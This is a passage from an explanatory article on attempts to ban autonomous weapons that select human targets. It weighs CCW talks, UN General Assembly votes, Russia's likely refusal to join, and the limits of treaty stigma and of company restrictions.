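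Lena Trabucco, writing for the Hoover Institution, argues that efforts to ban a technology usually fail once it becomes central to military power. Small armed drones are now central in Ukraine, but drones that choose their own human targets are not. States that want a treaty therefore still have some time, but less than when the CCW began discussing the subject in 2014.

### A treaty without the main military powers

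Løvold concludes that states serious about limiting AI weapons will have to act outside the CCW. They could start a separate process, as they did for mines and cluster munitions, or use the UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto. In 2013 the Assembly adopted the Arms Trade Treaty by majority vote after three states blocked consensus. Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* records that only five states voted against the November 2025 resolution. In October 2026, 163 states voted for another. Voting for a resolution that urges the CCW to make progress is much easier than joining a treaty, so fewer states would sign a treaty than voted for these resolutions.

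Russia has called moving the talks elsewhere "counterproductive", and it would almost certainly refuse to join the resulting treaty. Ukraine could then hardly risk giving up autonomous weapons, and Russia's other neighbours would have the same reason to refuse as the five of them that left the mine treaty. A treaty negotiated this way would therefore do little to restrain the armies most likely to use the weapons.

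A ban on autonomous weapons could still indirectly affect countries that don't join it. The mine treaty, for example, has made it harder for Finland to buy mines abroad. A similar treaty would slow the trade in complete autonomous weapons but would do much less about drones that armies assemble from civilian parts. Stigma would also be weaker than it is for mines, because a photograph of wreckage seldom shows whether a person or a machine chose the target.

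Restrictions by technology companies have a similar limit. After the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, OpenAI agreed to supply its models only through the cloud. Its national security chief said this would keep the models out of weapons. But CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* reports that the dispute has helped defence start-ups that want to put such models into weapons.

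A treaty among willing states would probably have its clearest effect on its members' police and border forces, which it could stop from adopting machines that choose which people to shoot. These forces rarely face jamming or a powerful enemy, so they would give up little, and their restraint would not depend on what Russia or the United States did. If a later war turned more governments against autonomous weapons, they would also have a tested definition to build on, as the delegates of 1925 had for gas.
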